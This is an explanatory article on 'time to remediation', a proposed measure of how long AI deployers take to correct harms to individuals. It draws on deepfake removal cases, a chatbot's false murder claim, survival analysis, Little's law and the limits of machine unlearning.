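# Time to remediation: how long deployers of AI systems take to correct harms to individuals

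## What time to remediation measures

Time to remediation is the time from the start of a harm to a person, or the first report of it, until someone has corrected the harm and checked that the correction lasted. In artificial intelligence (AI), it measures the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system on people, more than the system itself. Most AI safety figures are counts or rates, such as the number of incidents in the news in a given year or the share of test prompts that draw a harmful answer. A company can have the same rates whether it corrects a false accusation within an hour or leaves it up for a year.

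Software engineers, consumer lawyers and human rights lawyers have long cared about how quickly problems are fixed. Applying this concern to AI is newer, and most of the hard data comes from content platforms such as Instagram rather than from the companies that build AI models.

### One case, several clocks

On 2 October 2023 Elliston Berry, a fourteen-year-old in Aledo, Texas, woke to messages from a friend about nude pictures of her. A classmate had taken an innocent photo from her Instagram account and used an AI app to make her look nude. Within a day edited photos of nine girls were circulating at the school, according to The Texas Tribune's *A Texas teen was the victim of fake AI nudes* (2025). The classmate had opened Snapchat accounts, asked other students to connect, and sent the pictures to those who accepted.

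The harm started when someone first saw one of the pictures, but nobody has dated that moment. Discovery came on 2 October. The next stage is notice, a report telling the deployer (here, the platform) about a specific harm. Berry's mother, Anna McAdams, sent online requests to Snapchat, and the sheriff's department issued a warrant. Acknowledgement should follow notice, but in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Revenge Porn Victims, Experts Share Powerful Testimony During Hearing in Dallas*, McAdams describes having no answer to the requests or the warrant by mid-June 2024.

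Containment stops a harm from growing but does not undo what has already happened. In this case it would have meant shutting down the accounts that sent the pictures. The school identified the student within a week, but the accounts stayed up. McAdams told KVUE, a Texas television station, that more pictures kept appearing through the first day and into the second.

Snapchat removed the images only after McAdams met the staff of Senator Ted Cruz, who contacted the company. Fox 4's *Sen. Ted Cruz proposes new legislation* reports that the images then came down within an hour.

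The last stage is checking that the correction held, and victims tend to do this themselves. Berry (2024) told the committee in *Testimony of Ms. Elliston Berry* that removing the photos from Snapchat did not wipe them off people's devices, and that she would live in fear of their return. Hollie Toups, another witness at the hearing, searched the internet every day for months to make sure her own pictures had not come back.

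Each pair of stages gives a different response time for the same events:

| From | To | Length in Berry's case |
|---|---|---|
| First picture sent | Removal from Snapchat | Eight and a half months or more |
| Discovery | Removal from Snapchat | About eight and a half months |
| Family's first report | Snapchat's reply | Still open in mid-June 2024 |
| Family's first report | Removal (the notice-to-action time) | Months |
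| Contact from the senator's office | Removal | Within an hour |
| Discovery | Last copy gone | Unknown, perhaps never |

A company that measured from the first message it acted on would record a remediation time of one hour, while from Berry's perspective it would be about six thousand hours. The chronology comes from the family and from a senator who was promoting a bill, and the one-hour figure helps their case, but the accounts agree that the pictures stayed up for more than eight months.

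Measured time to remediation can also be too short if a report is closed before the harm is corrected. *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024), from the Oversight Board that reviews Meta's content decisions, describes such a case. A user reported an AI-generated nude on Instagram that resembled an Indian public figure. Nobody reviewed the report within 48 hours, so Meta's system closed it automatically, and then closed the user's appeal too. Meta removed the image only after the Board took up the case. Timing the report from opening to closing would have given 48 hours, even though the image was still online.

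The same decision covers an AI-generated nude resembling an American public figure, which Meta's software removed automatically. Meta had already judged an identical picture and stored a digital fingerprint of it in a matching bank, so the new copy needed no fresh review. It had not banked the Indian image until the Board asked why. Meta explained that it had relied on media reports to bank the American one, and that the Indian case had no such coverage. (McAdams had complained of much the same thing: had the girls been Taylor Swift, she told the senators, the pictures would have come down at once.)

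Sometimes the deployer has a warning before anyone complains. The Oversight Board's *Non-Public Figures Need More Protection Over Sexualized Deepfakes* concerns a sexualised and reportedly AI-generated video of a woman that a user posted on Instagram in September 2025. Meta's automated system flagged the post the next day, but nobody reviewed it. A few days later two users reported it, one of them a friend of the woman. When the Board raised the case, Meta restricted the video to adults but left it up, and the Board then ruled that Meta had to remove it. Measuring time to remediation from notice excludes the days between Meta's own flag and the first report. Meta also argued that it had no sign of a real victim, because the woman had not complained. Under the definition of notice above, her friend's report was enough.

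### The clocks that companies and laws use

The US Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, gives platforms 48 hours from the victim's report to remove a nonconsensual intimate image. Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems*, a guide for organisations that run such systems, measures time from when staff declare an incident. It recommends a containment step within 60 minutes, wider blocking within 24 hours, and a fix at the source over the following days or weeks. After each stage, it calls for a watch period to check that the measure worked, since an AI system can give different outputs to the same input and one passing test proves little. But the guide is only advice, with no record of how fast anyone has followed it, and its time limits don't cover complaints that never lead staff to declare an incident.

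Engineers can sometimes time a failure from when it began. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) studies 156 serious failures in Microsoft's service for running AI models between April and June 2025. It measures time to detect and time to mitigate from the start of the failure, and time to diagnose from detection. Three quarters of the April failures were over within about 32 hours, and three quarters of the May failures within about 49. Monitors caught roughly 74% of the failures before any customer complained. Server logs date outages like these to the second, but they don't mark when a system makes a false statement about a private person.

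Laws on AI incidents mostly set deadlines for reporting to the government, and a company can meet those deadlines while the harm continues. Under the EU AI Act, the deadline is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious incidents. California gives developers of the most advanced models fifteen days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

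The European Commission's draft reporting form has fields for a start date, a detection date and an end date. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the form doesn't define "end date". A company could enter the day it fixed the system or the day the harm ended. If a faulty model has refused someone a benefit, those dates may be months apart, because fixing the model doesn't reverse the refusal.

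### Who acts, and on which harms

The provider is the organisation that develops an AI system or places it on the market. It is often also the deployer, as when an AI laboratory runs its own chatbot. A platform hosts what its users post, and it is also a deployer when it runs its own AI, as Meta does with its automated flagging.

In Berry's case, whoever ran the undressing app was a deployer, but only Snapchat could remove the pictures from its platform. Anyone reporting a time to remediation therefore has to say which organisation it covers and when it starts. Regulators set deadlines and can check whether companies meet them, but Berry had no regulator to turn to, and a senator's staff got the pictures removed by phone.

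Detection often depends on the person harmed. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. They add that providers and deployers may be unable to detect some harms with diffuse effects, which leaves detection entirely to the people affected. If so, a deployer with a hard-to-find complaint form will receive few notices and may appear to correct harms very promptly.

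Five kinds of harm to an individual recur in the evidence: a false statement about a named person, a sexual image, the loss of an account, a wrong decision (on a benefit or a loan, for example) and the disclosure of personal data. Each involves an identifiable person, an event that began at some point, and an organisation able to act on it. How far the organisation can undo the harm varies greatly, since it can restore an account but cannot make strangers forget a disclosed address.

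Official definitions of an AI incident cover more than harm to individuals. The definition adopted in 2024 by the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, also includes damage to infrastructure and the environment. California's includes theft of a model's weights and loss of control over a model, when these cause death or injury. The time taken to remedy harm to one person is not a suitable measure for most of these additional cases.

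Time to remediation is also a poor measure of slow harms. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, warns that growing dependency on a system, subtle persuasion and chronic emotional distress rarely produce a single reportable event. Without such an event, there is no starting point for measuring remediation time, so a deployer could have short remediation times and still be causing these harms.

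### Where the idea comes from

Time to remediation comes most directly from incident response in software and computer security. Security teams track "dwell time", which is how long an intruder is inside a network before anyone notices, and the time taken to identify and contain a breach. *AIR* (2026), a paper on automatic incident response for AI agents, notes that these periods often run from days to months, while its own system works at the scale of a single step in an agent's task.

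Consumer law can require a company to answer an individual complaint by a deadline. The US Fair Credit Billing Act of 1974 sets separate deadlines for acknowledging and resolving billing disputes. A card company must acknowledge a dispute within 30 days and resolve it within two billing cycles, or 90 days at most.

The idea that a harmed person is owed a remedy, and not only a reply, comes from human rights standards. The Universal Declaration of 1948 includes a right to an effective remedy, and the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011) call for company grievance procedures with an indicative time frame for each stage. The Oversight Board followed this tradition when it warned that even a 48-hour wait for review can harm victims of sexual deepfakes, and that automatically closing their appeals could have a significant human rights impact.

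### What AI safety measurement counts now

Few of the many measures researchers have built for AI concern what happens to people after a system harms them. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collects 791 measures of whether AI systems live up to ethical principles, drawn from 257 computing papers. About 90% fall under fairness, transparency, privacy or trust. Of these measures, 57.3% assess the model and 42.6% its outputs (a measure can do both), while 25.4% assess the interaction between user and output.

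They found no measures for technology-facilitated violence, the heading that would best fit Berry's case. They also found no instance in which researchers had traced a measurement of a component to a harm that users experienced. Only 26.9% of the measures came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result. The categories they describe do not include how long a harm lasts.

The review's main search stopped at August 2023, and it covers published research, so it cannot show what companies track privately. The nearest evidence on that is the survey by Sidhu and colleagues of the public safety frameworks of eleven AI developers. About half described a dedicated process for responding to incidents. NVIDIA's framework mentions reducing how long a hazard lasts, but the survey compares such things as reporting channels, bug bounties and red-teaming, and has nothing on how quickly a company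 corrects a harm to a user.

Incident databases count events. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database, which is built from volunteers' submissions, and 9,218 in the OECD's monitor, which draws on clusters of news articles. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) compares the fields the main repositories record, including type and severity of harm, sector and geography, but does not list duration. For example, the AI Incident Database's *Elliston Berry* page gives only one date, 15 October 2023, which is neither the day she found the pictures nor the day they came down.

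The proposal to make duration a core safety metric for AI has no founding paper. It combines the timestamps of incident response, the complaint deadlines of consumer law and the human right to a remedy, all discussed above. Reviews of AI measurement describe the gap it addresses but do not propose filling it this way. Sidhu and colleagues come close because they want monitoring to preserve evidence of how long a harm persisted, but they treat duration as one item in an incident record, not as a headline figure for judging a deployer.

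Among standards bodies, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) comes closest to recommending a measure of time to remediation. *Measure*, part of the voluntary playbook for its AI Risk Management Framework, suggests that organisations collect incident response times as a safety statistic, document complaints together with the time to respond, and report the time to repair software bugs. These times are useful to track, but a deployer could record all three without learning how long any one person lived with a harm, because a response may not correct the harm and a bug fix may not help people the bug has already hurt. NIST is now revising the framework and will update the playbook afterwards. The AI standards of ISO, IEEE and the European committees CEN and CENELEC may go further than NIST's, but as of July 2026 Sidhu and colleagues still considered the lack of standardised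 monitoring and reporting requirements a significant gap.

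## How to calculate the duration of harm

Suppose two deployers' chatbots make false accusations against real people. In one month, Deployer A's chatbot makes 1,000, and A corrects each one after 6 hours. Deployer B's chatbot makes 100, and each stands for 30 days. The people A wronged lived with a false accusation for a total of 6,000 hours (1,000 × 6), and the people B wronged for 72,000 hours (100 × 720). Measured in person-hours, B did twelve times as much harm, although its chatbot made a tenth as many false accusations.

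### Incidence times duration

Person-hours are incidence (the number of new harms in a period) multiplied by mean duration. The same multiplication gives prevalence, the number of harms still uncorrected at a given moment. Epidemiologists have long used this relationship for diseases. Queuing theorists call it Little's law, and *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) proves it in a few lines.

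Let T be the length of the period in hours, N the number of harms that start in it, and A the total person-hours of harm. Then:

- the average number of open harms is L = A / T
- the number of new harms per hour is λ = N / T
- the mean duration is W = A / N

Multiplying λ by W gives (N / T) × (A / N) = A / T, which is L.

Each harm is counted once in every hour it remains open, so summing the number of open harms over all hours gives the same total as summing the durations of all harms. Dividing each deployer's total by the 720 hours in a 30-day month gives its average number of uncorrected accusations at any moment, which is about 8 for A (6,000 / 720) and 100 for B.

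This short proof assumes that no harm is open when the period starts or ends. The equation still holds without that assumption, as Little shows, but then N has to include the harms already open at the start, and W covers only the hours inside the period. W is the full duration of a typical harm only in a steady state, when harms end about as fast as new ones begin. *Type 1 diabetes in 2017*, which estimates how many people live with the disease by multiplying new cases by mean duration, states that it assumes a steady state.

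Dividing the number of open harms by the number of new harms per day gives the average duration in a steady state, but AI products often grow too fast to reach one. If a company launched a product ten days ago that causes 100 harms a day, each lasting 30 days, it now has 1,000 open harms. Dividing 1,000 by 100 gives a duration of 10 days, a third of the true figure.

Prevalence can also rise either because new cases occur more often or because each case lasts longer. Oregon State University's textbook chapter *Measures of Disease Frequency* gives the example of HIV, where prevalence rose from the late 1990s while incidence held steady, because new drugs kept patients alive for longer. Similarly, a deployer's backlog of uncorrected harms may grow because its model causes harm more often or because its staff take longer to correct each harm, and the deployer needs to know which in order to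 fix the problem.

Power companies in the United States already report how often the average customer loses power, how long an outage lasts on average, and the product of the two, which is the customer's total time without power. In 2024 the average customer in Hawaii lost power 2.6 times, for about 123 minutes each time. The average customer in Nebraska lost it 1.2 times, but for 521 minutes each time. The US Energy Information Administration's *Reliability Metrics Using Any Method of U.S. Distribution System by State* lists the totals as 321 minutes in Hawaii and 642 in Nebraska.

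### Cases that are still open

The mean duration of harm is awkward to measure because some harms are still going on when the data are collected. Only a minimum duration is known for these cases, which statisticians call censored.

Suppose ten people report fake sexual images of themselves to a platform, and a researcher follows each report for 240 hours after the platform receives it. The platform removes seven of the images, after 4, 10, 20, 30, 44, 100 and 200 hours. The other three are still up at 240 hours, when the researcher stops tracking them.

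A company that counts only its seven closed cases will find a median time to correction of 30 hours, with five of the seven (71%) corrected within 48 hours. Both figures leave out the three people whose harms it has not yet corrected. When all ten people are counted, the median is 44 hours, and the company corrected 50% of the harms within 48 hours.

The survival curve is the share of cases still uncorrected after each length of time. The usual way to estimate it is the Kaplan-Meier method, which medical researchers use for the time to death or relapse. At each moment when a case closes, the researcher takes the share of open cases that stay open and multiplies it by the running total:

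| Hours since notice | Open just before | Still open just after | Share uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 9 | 1 × 9/10 = 0.9 |
| 10 | 9 | 8 | 0.9 × 8/9 = 0.8 |
| 20 | 8 | 7 | 0.8 × 7/8 = 0.7 |
| 30 | 7 | 6 | 0.7 × 6/7 = 0.6 |
| 44 | 6 | 5 | 0.6 × 5/6 = 0.5 |
| 100 | 5 | 4 | 0.5 × 4/5 = 0.4 |
| 200 | 4 | 3 | 0.4 × 3/4 = 0.3 |

The median is the time at which the curve first reaches 0.5. Here the curve stays at 0.5 from 44 to 100 hours, so the median is 44 hours, when the platform had corrected half the cases.

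So far the method gives the same result as simple counting, because the researcher watched every open case for the same 240 hours. In real data, reports arrive on different days. Suppose one of the three open cases came in only 36 hours before the researcher stopped. Nobody knows whether the platform will remove that image by hour 48. Counting the case as uncorrected gives 50% corrected within 48 hours, and dropping it gives 5 out of 9, or 56%. Kaplan-Meier counts the case as open for the 36 hours it was observed, then removes it from the count. That leaves five open cases at hour 44 instead of six. One of them is corrected then, so the share uncorrected falls to 0.6 × 4/5 = 0.48, and the estimate is 52% corrected.

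The method assumes what *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) calls non-informative censoring, which means that cases that drop out of view are as likely to end soon as cases that stay in view. This assumption can easily fail for harms to individuals. A victim who gives up on a complaint after a month probably had a harder case than one who got an answer. Meta's system closed the report about the Indian public figure without review. Treating that report as a case that dropped out of view would be wrong, because reports that nobody reviews are likely to be the slow ones. It is more accurate to count the case as open until someone checks the picture.

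### What an average hides

The mean for the ten cases needs a cut-off because three of them are still open. Counting each open case as 240 hours gives a total of 1,128 hours (408 for the seven closed cases and 720 for the three open ones) and a mean of 112.8 hours. This mean equals the area under the survival curve up to hour 240. The closed cases alone have a mean of 58 hours.

The three open cases account for 64% of the hours of harm the researcher observed. If they stay open for a year, the mean rises to about 2,670 hours, or 111 days, while the median stays at 44 hours. Clark and colleagues note that medical researchers seldom use the mean for survival times because a few long ones distort it. Avoiding the mean makes sense when describing a typical patient, but a regulator asking how much harm a deployer caused needs to count the long cases, and the median would not change if they became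 ten times longer.

The mean also doesn't show how harm is distributed among people. One hundred people harmed for an hour each and one person harmed for a hundred hours both total 100 person-hours.

Electricity regulators have found that average outage figures can improve while some customers keep losing power for long periods, according to the consultancy paper *Customer-Focused Reliability Metrics* (Small, 2026). About fifteen US jurisdictions and British Columbia therefore require or encourage power companies to report customer-level figures, such as the share of customers who spent more than a set number of hours without power in a year. Connecticut's threshold is eight hours.

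A survival curve shows the share of victims still waiting after any given time. In the ten-case example, 50% of victims waited more than 48 hours and 40% more than a week. Small also cites a 2025 study by EPRI, an electricity research institute, which found that several thresholds are more informative than one. That seems right for AI harms too, because a deployer with a single 48-hour threshold has little reason to hurry once 48 hours have passed.

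The electricity measure is also useful because it adds up all the outages one customer has in a year. If a stalker posts the same picture five times and the platform removes it after 40 hours each time, every removal meets a 48-hour standard, but the victim has been harmed for 200 hours.

Power companies also report their figures with and without "major events" such as hurricanes. In Florida in 2024, the average customer lost power for 66 minutes excluding major events and 22 hours including them. The CPUC (2026), California's utilities regulator, uses the figure with major events to see what customers went through and the one without them to see how the system runs from day to day. Deployers will presumably want to exclude surges in reports, such as the week in which a new image tool goes viral. They can reasonably report ordinary weeks separately, but the main figure should include the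 victims of the surge.

### Why a snapshot misleads

If an inspector visits a deployer on one day and averages how long all the open cases have been open, the result will usually be too high.

Suppose ten new harms occur on a platform each day. Nine last one day and one lasts 91 days, so the mean duration is 10 days. An inspector who visits on a given day would find 9 short cases open and 91 long ones, one from each of the previous 91 days. The long cases would make up 91% of the open cases, although they are a tenth of all harms.

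*Estimating duration in sex work from cross-sectional studies* (Knight, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula. The mean full duration of the cases open on a given day is the true mean for all cases multiplied by (1 + CV²), where CV is the standard deviation of the durations divided by their mean. For this platform, this gives 10 days × 8.29, or about 83 days.

A second bias works in the opposite direction. The inspector sees cases on average halfway through, so they have been open for an average of about 41 days when she lists them, which is still four times the true mean. The two biases cancel when CV is 1. This happens, for example, with an exponential distribution, in which a case that has been open for a month is as likely to close tomorrow as one that opened today.

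Mistakes of this kind can survive in published research for years. Earlier estimates, based on surveys of women currently in sex work, put the average time that women in Africa spend in it at 5.5 years. Knight and colleagues corrected for both biases and estimated 2.1 years.

Looking only at closed cases makes a deployer seem faster than it is, and looking only at open ones makes it seem slower. Researchers can avoid both problems by tracking every harm that started in a given month, or every notice that arrived in that month, from then on.

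### Weighting by severity and audience

Most people would consider an hour with a fake nude in circulation worse than an hour locked out of a photo-sharing account, but the calculation so far counts every hour of harm equally.

Little's law holds separately for each class of item, so a regulator can work out the person-hours for each kind of harm, multiply each total by a weight, and add them up. Changing the harms in the opening example shows how much depends on the weights. Let Deployer A's 1,000 harms now be sexual images and Deployer B's 100 be wrongly locked accounts:

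| | Deployer A | Deployer B |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of harm | Sexual image | Locked account |
| Number of harms | 1,000 | 100 |
| Mean duration | 6 hours | 720 hours |
| Person-hours | 6,000 | 72,000 |
| Weight per hour | 20 | 1 |
| Weighted total | 120,000 | 72,000 |

A now comes out worse. The ranking changes when the weight on sexual images passes 12, because B started with twelve times as many person-hours. The weight of 20 is invented, and any real one would be a moral judgment that people could reasonably dispute. Readers can't check that judgment if a deployer publishes only a weighted total, but they can apply their own weights if it publishes the person-hours for each kind of harm.

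Audience size can reverse a ranking in the same way. Take the false accusations again, and suppose that 50 people an hour read each of A's and one person an hour reads each of B's. People then read A's accusations 300,000 times and B's 72,000 times. (Real audiences arrive unevenly. The section on illegal content covers the takedown delays that researchers have fitted and what a delay costs.)

But audience weights can badly understate harm to private people. Small describes a similar effect in electricity, where averages across all customers reward companies for improving service where they have the most customers, and thinly populated areas can lose out. A platform with an audience-weighted target would score best by protecting celebrities. The pictures of Elliston Berry spread through one school in Texas, a tiny audience by Snapchat's standards, but they were the people she saw every day.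 Audience size probably works better as one factor in judging severity than as a multiplier.

### Rates and their denominators

Incidence is even harder to measure than duration. If a deployer's reported harms double in a year, its system may have got worse, more people may be using it, or more victims may have learned how to complain. Telling these apart requires dividing the number of harms by the number of opportunities for harm, but for most AI systems nobody knows the number of opportunities. Santoro (2026) calls this the most important unsolved measurement challenge in the field in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*.

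Self-driving cars are the exception, because companies and regulators can count miles. But *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that severe crashes are so rare that it takes hundreds of millions of miles to prove a difference in safety.

People also disagree about what to count. For AI in hospitals, Santoro lists three candidates: model outputs, clinical decisions that a model informs, and patient visits in which a model is running. A hospital with 10 harmed patients, 2,000 visits, 10,000 AI-assisted decisions and 400,000 model outputs would have a harm rate of 5 per thousand visits, 1 per thousand decisions or 0.025 per thousand outputs. A vendor would prefer the smallest figure. Santoro argues that each choice also implies a view about who is responsible, since a rate per output describes the model and a rate per visit describes the hospital.

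*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* estimates one of the missing denominators, the number of conversations in which US users bring up suicide or self-harm with a chatbot. It estimates that there were about 4 million in 2024 and 12 million in 2025, and that chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it in about 2.4 million and 4 million of them, respectively. By these estimates, the rate of such responses fell from 60% to 33% while their number rose by two thirds. The figures are extrapolated from OpenAI's published data to all chatbots, and the paper rates its confidence in them as medium.

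Counts from news reports are even less reliable. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used the AI Incident Database to infer which phase self-driving incidents were in, from rare to widespread, and compared the results with the reports that companies must file in California. Agreement was 0.062, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a report on insuring AI agents, finds that AI use is growing much faster than incidents. It also warns that its incident index combines actual harms, misuse that companies stopped, and lawsuits.

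Mean duration avoids much of this trouble because it is averaged over the harms themselves. Calculating how fast Snapchat removes the fake nudes that people report doesn't require knowing how many pictures its users send. But harms that nobody reports are missing from the durations as well as the counts, and comparing the total person-hours of harm at a large deployer and a small one still requires some measure of size.

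### Does a duration metric excuse frequent harm?

The most serious objection to measuring duration is that prevention matters more. A person is better off never being falsely accused than having the accusation removed after six hours. Sidhu and colleagues take prevention to be the main goal of incident analysis. A company could cite a good duration figure while harming people every day, and the money it spends on a fast complaints team can't go toward a better model.

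The objection is stronger because a deployer can lower its mean duration by harming more people. Suppose Deployer B, whose 100 accusations each took 720 hours to correct, makes another 900 that it corrects within an hour. Its mean duration drops from 720 hours to about 73, although it has harmed ten times as many people.

Mean duration can also rise while total harm falls. In South Dakota, excluding major events, the number of power outages per customer fell from 0.89 in 2023 to 0.72 in 2024, and total minutes without power per customer fell from 63.2 to 62.1. The mean length of an outage rose from 71 minutes to 86. If a company prevents mostly short outages, the remaining ones are longer on average. A deployer that prevented mostly the harms that are quickest to correct would likewise look worse on mean duration. This can happen without any dishonesty, and the section on audits covers how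 companies might game the figures.

Defenders of the metric reply that it was never meant to be used alone. Total harm is incidence times duration, so the 900 extra accusations raise B's total from 72,000 person-hours to 72,900. They also argue that how long harms last matters if prevention can't stop all of them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on normal accident theory, which holds that severe incidents are inevitable over time in complex systems, and adds that checks before release may not catch every problem.

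This reply works against using duration alone or incidence alone. It is weaker against the worry about excuses, because if the two are simply multiplied, a deployer can harm twice as many people for half as long and end up with the same total. The total would also be zero for a harm corrected instantly, even though some damage happens at once, such as the shock of seeing a fake nude of oneself, which removal cannot undo.

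One fix is to add a fixed amount for each harm, so that total harm is *N* × (*a* + *W*), where *a* is the damage done at the start, expressed in hours of continuing harm. Halving the duration then no longer makes up for doubling the number of victims. For the two deployers in the opening example, the totals are equal when *a* is about 73 hours. Anyone who thinks the initial damage from a false accusation is as bad as four more days of living with it should prefer Deployer B, even though it takes longer to correct harms. Nobody has measured *a* for any AI harm, so a deployer should publish the number of harms and their durations next to any combined total.

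## When a harm counts as corrected

Harms to people usually end in stages, but the durations in the previous section were measured as if correction happened at a single moment. A platform can delete a fake picture while copies remain on people's phones, and a benefits office can restart a payment without repaying the months it withheld. A deployer that decides which stage counts as correction can largely choose its own time to remediation.

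Human rights guidance already separates some of these stages. *The corporate responsibility to respect human rights* (2011), a guide from the UN human rights office (OHCHR), defines mitigation as action that reduces the extent of a harm, with any remaining harm still requiring remediation. Containment is mitigation in this sense.

### Six questions

Completeness is how much of the harm to the person the deployer has undone. Six questions cover most of it:

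- Has the act stopped? The platform has taken the picture down, or the chatbot no longer gives the false answer.
- Are the copies gone? Copies include reposts (the section on legal deadlines covers the US duty to remove duplicates), saved conversations, and records that the deployer passed to other organisations.
- Has someone redone the later decisions? A false fraud flag may have led a second agency to refuse something else.
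- Has the deployer repaid the losses? Late fees and interest on loans count too.
- Has the deployer told the person? People who don't know that their record is clean may not reapply for what they lost.
- Has the harm stayed away? Only a check some time after the correction can show this.

Most of these have a counterpart in the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, whose list of remedies includes restitution, compensation and guarantees of non-repetition. The list also includes apologies and punishment, which can matter a great deal to a victim, but a regulator can't tell from either whether the harm is still going on.

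The deployer can't answer all six questions by itself. Its records show whether it has repaid money, but only the girl in the picture is likely to know that the picture is still going round her school. Under the Guiding Principles, companies should track their responses using feedback from the people affected. The commentary adds that a company that is the subject of a complaint cannot legitimately decide the outcome alone.

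### A scale from containment to restoration

A regulator could turn the answers into five levels:

| Level | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Open | The act continues, or the harm is still growing |
| Contained | The act has stopped and the harm has stopped growing |
| Cleared | No copies remain where the deployer can reach them, and it has asked others to delete theirs |
| Repaired | Later decisions are redone, losses are repaid and the person knows |
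| Restored | The person is where they would have been without the harm, and a later check finds no recurrence |

A case reaches a level only if it also meets the requirements of every level above it in the table. Requirements that don't apply, such as repayment when nobody lost money, are ignored. Each level has its own time to remediation and its own survival curve, so a deployer could report that it contained half its cases within two days and repaired half within three months. If the harm returns, the case goes back to Open and the clock does not reset.

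The levels shouldn't be averaged. Nothing makes the step from Open to Contained the same size as the step from Repaired to Restored.

Elliston Berry's case reached Contained when Snapchat took her pictures down after about eight and a half months. Nobody outside the company knows whether it searched its service for other copies. Even if it did, it had no access to her classmates' phones. Cleared describes what the deployer has done and Restored describes the person's situation, so the case could reach Cleared while Berry still had reason to fear that the pictures would return.

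It is harder to say when a false chatbot statement has been corrected. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile, asked ChatGPT who he was. The chatbot answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year sentence. It correctly gave his home town and the number of his sons. noyb (2025), a privacy group in Vienna, complained to Norway's data protection authority on his behalf, and described OpenAI's reply to his own complaint as a template answer. OpenAI told the BBC that the case concerned an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since updated its models (BBC, *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*).

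ChatGPT stopped telling the story. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* reports noyb's explanation that the chatbot now searches the web before it answers. That would put the case at Contained, as a side effect of a product update. The original conversation still existed when noyb complained. noyb asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the false output, adjust the model to answer accurately about Holmen, and notify everyone who had received the output.

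Even Contained is uncertain here, because the evidence about the original failure is thin. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen* notes that noyb published only a screenshot and not the full conversation, in which Holmen had earlier asked about his brother. The Decoder tried to reproduce the claim on five chatbots and failed, but a few failed attempts prove little. If a chatbot told a false story in one answer out of a hundred, a tester who asked a hundred times would have a 37% chance of never seeing it. It takes about 300 answers in a row without the false story to be 95% sure that the rate is below 1%.

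The third case is invented (a later section covers inquiries into real ones). A city's system wrongly flags a tenant for undeclared income and stops her housing benefit of €900 a month on 1 March. She reports the error on 8 March. The city restarts the payments on 1 May, but she is still behind with the rent, so her landlord evicts her on 20 May. On 1 June the city repays the missing €1,800 and her late fees. The tax office, which also received the flag, holds back her refund until 1 August.

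| Question | Berry's pictures | Holmen's false story | The tenant's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act stopped? | After about 8.5 months | Apparently | 54 days after notice |
| Copies gone? | No, on phones | Not as of March 2025 | 146 days |
| Later decisions redone? | None known | None known | 146 days |
| Losses repaid? | Not known | None claimed | 85 days |
| Person told? | No reply by mid-June 2024 | Template reply | With the repayment |
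| Stayed away? | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown until the next review |
| Level reached | Contained | Contained, probably | Repaired |

The city would probably report 54 days, the time until its staff closed the ticket. The tenant waited 146 days for a clean record, and she has not regained her home.

### Filters and unlearning

Even checking whether copies are gone is hard with a language model. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, and the model has no separate entry for each person that an engineer could look up and correct. When noyb complained in 2024 about a wrong date of birth, OpenAI answered that it could not correct such data and could only block certain prompts, according to heise online.

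Blocking prompts or filtering answers is containment. This leaves the model's weights unchanged, so a differently worded question may get past the filter, and another product built on the same model may not have the filter. A filter on a name also blocks true answers about that person and everyone who shares the name.

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) calls this suppression and contrasts it with removal, which aims to take the influence of particular training data out of the model. The surest way to remove that influence is to delete the data and train a new model from scratch. This is often too expensive for today's largest models, although a company could collect many people's requests and retrain once for all of them. Some cheaper methods give the same guarantee by arranging the training so that only part of it needs repeating. Others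 adjust the existing weights and come with a proof that the result is probably similar to a retrained model, but researchers developed nearly all of these for simpler systems that sort inputs into fixed categories.

Retraining doesn't guarantee good answers either, since models generalise beyond their training data. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a model trained without any copyrighted image of Spiderman, which might still produce something very like him. The point applies even more strongly to Holmen, because presumably no document in ChatGPT's training data described him as a murderer, so there was nothing to delete. A model with less information about him might invent more. Giving ChatGPT access to true information through web search seems to have helped.

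Researchers are still working on machine unlearning, which changes a model's weights directly, and the results up to late 2026 are mixed. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey, concludes that selective forgetting is possible but that most methods trade off practicality, completeness and robustness. *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* (2026) reports that further training may change how a model retrieves a fact without removing the fact. The problem is worst when the target is a whole entity, such as a person, because many other facts connect to it.

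In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained a model to memorise the birth years, blood types, postcodes and social insurance numbers of 400 fictional people. They then used five unlearning methods to erase some of this information, and found that much of the erased data was still recoverable. With one method, the model typically gave nonsense when asked directly for a postcode, so a deployer that checked only by asking would have recorded a success. The researchers nevertheless recovered nearly all the postcodes the model was supposed to have forgotten.

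The researchers, however, had full access to the model's internals, which a stranger typing questions into a chatbot lacks. If the victim is worried about what strangers will read, good suppression may be almost as useful as removal. The difference matters much more for models whose weights anyone can download, because whoever runs the model can leave out the filter.

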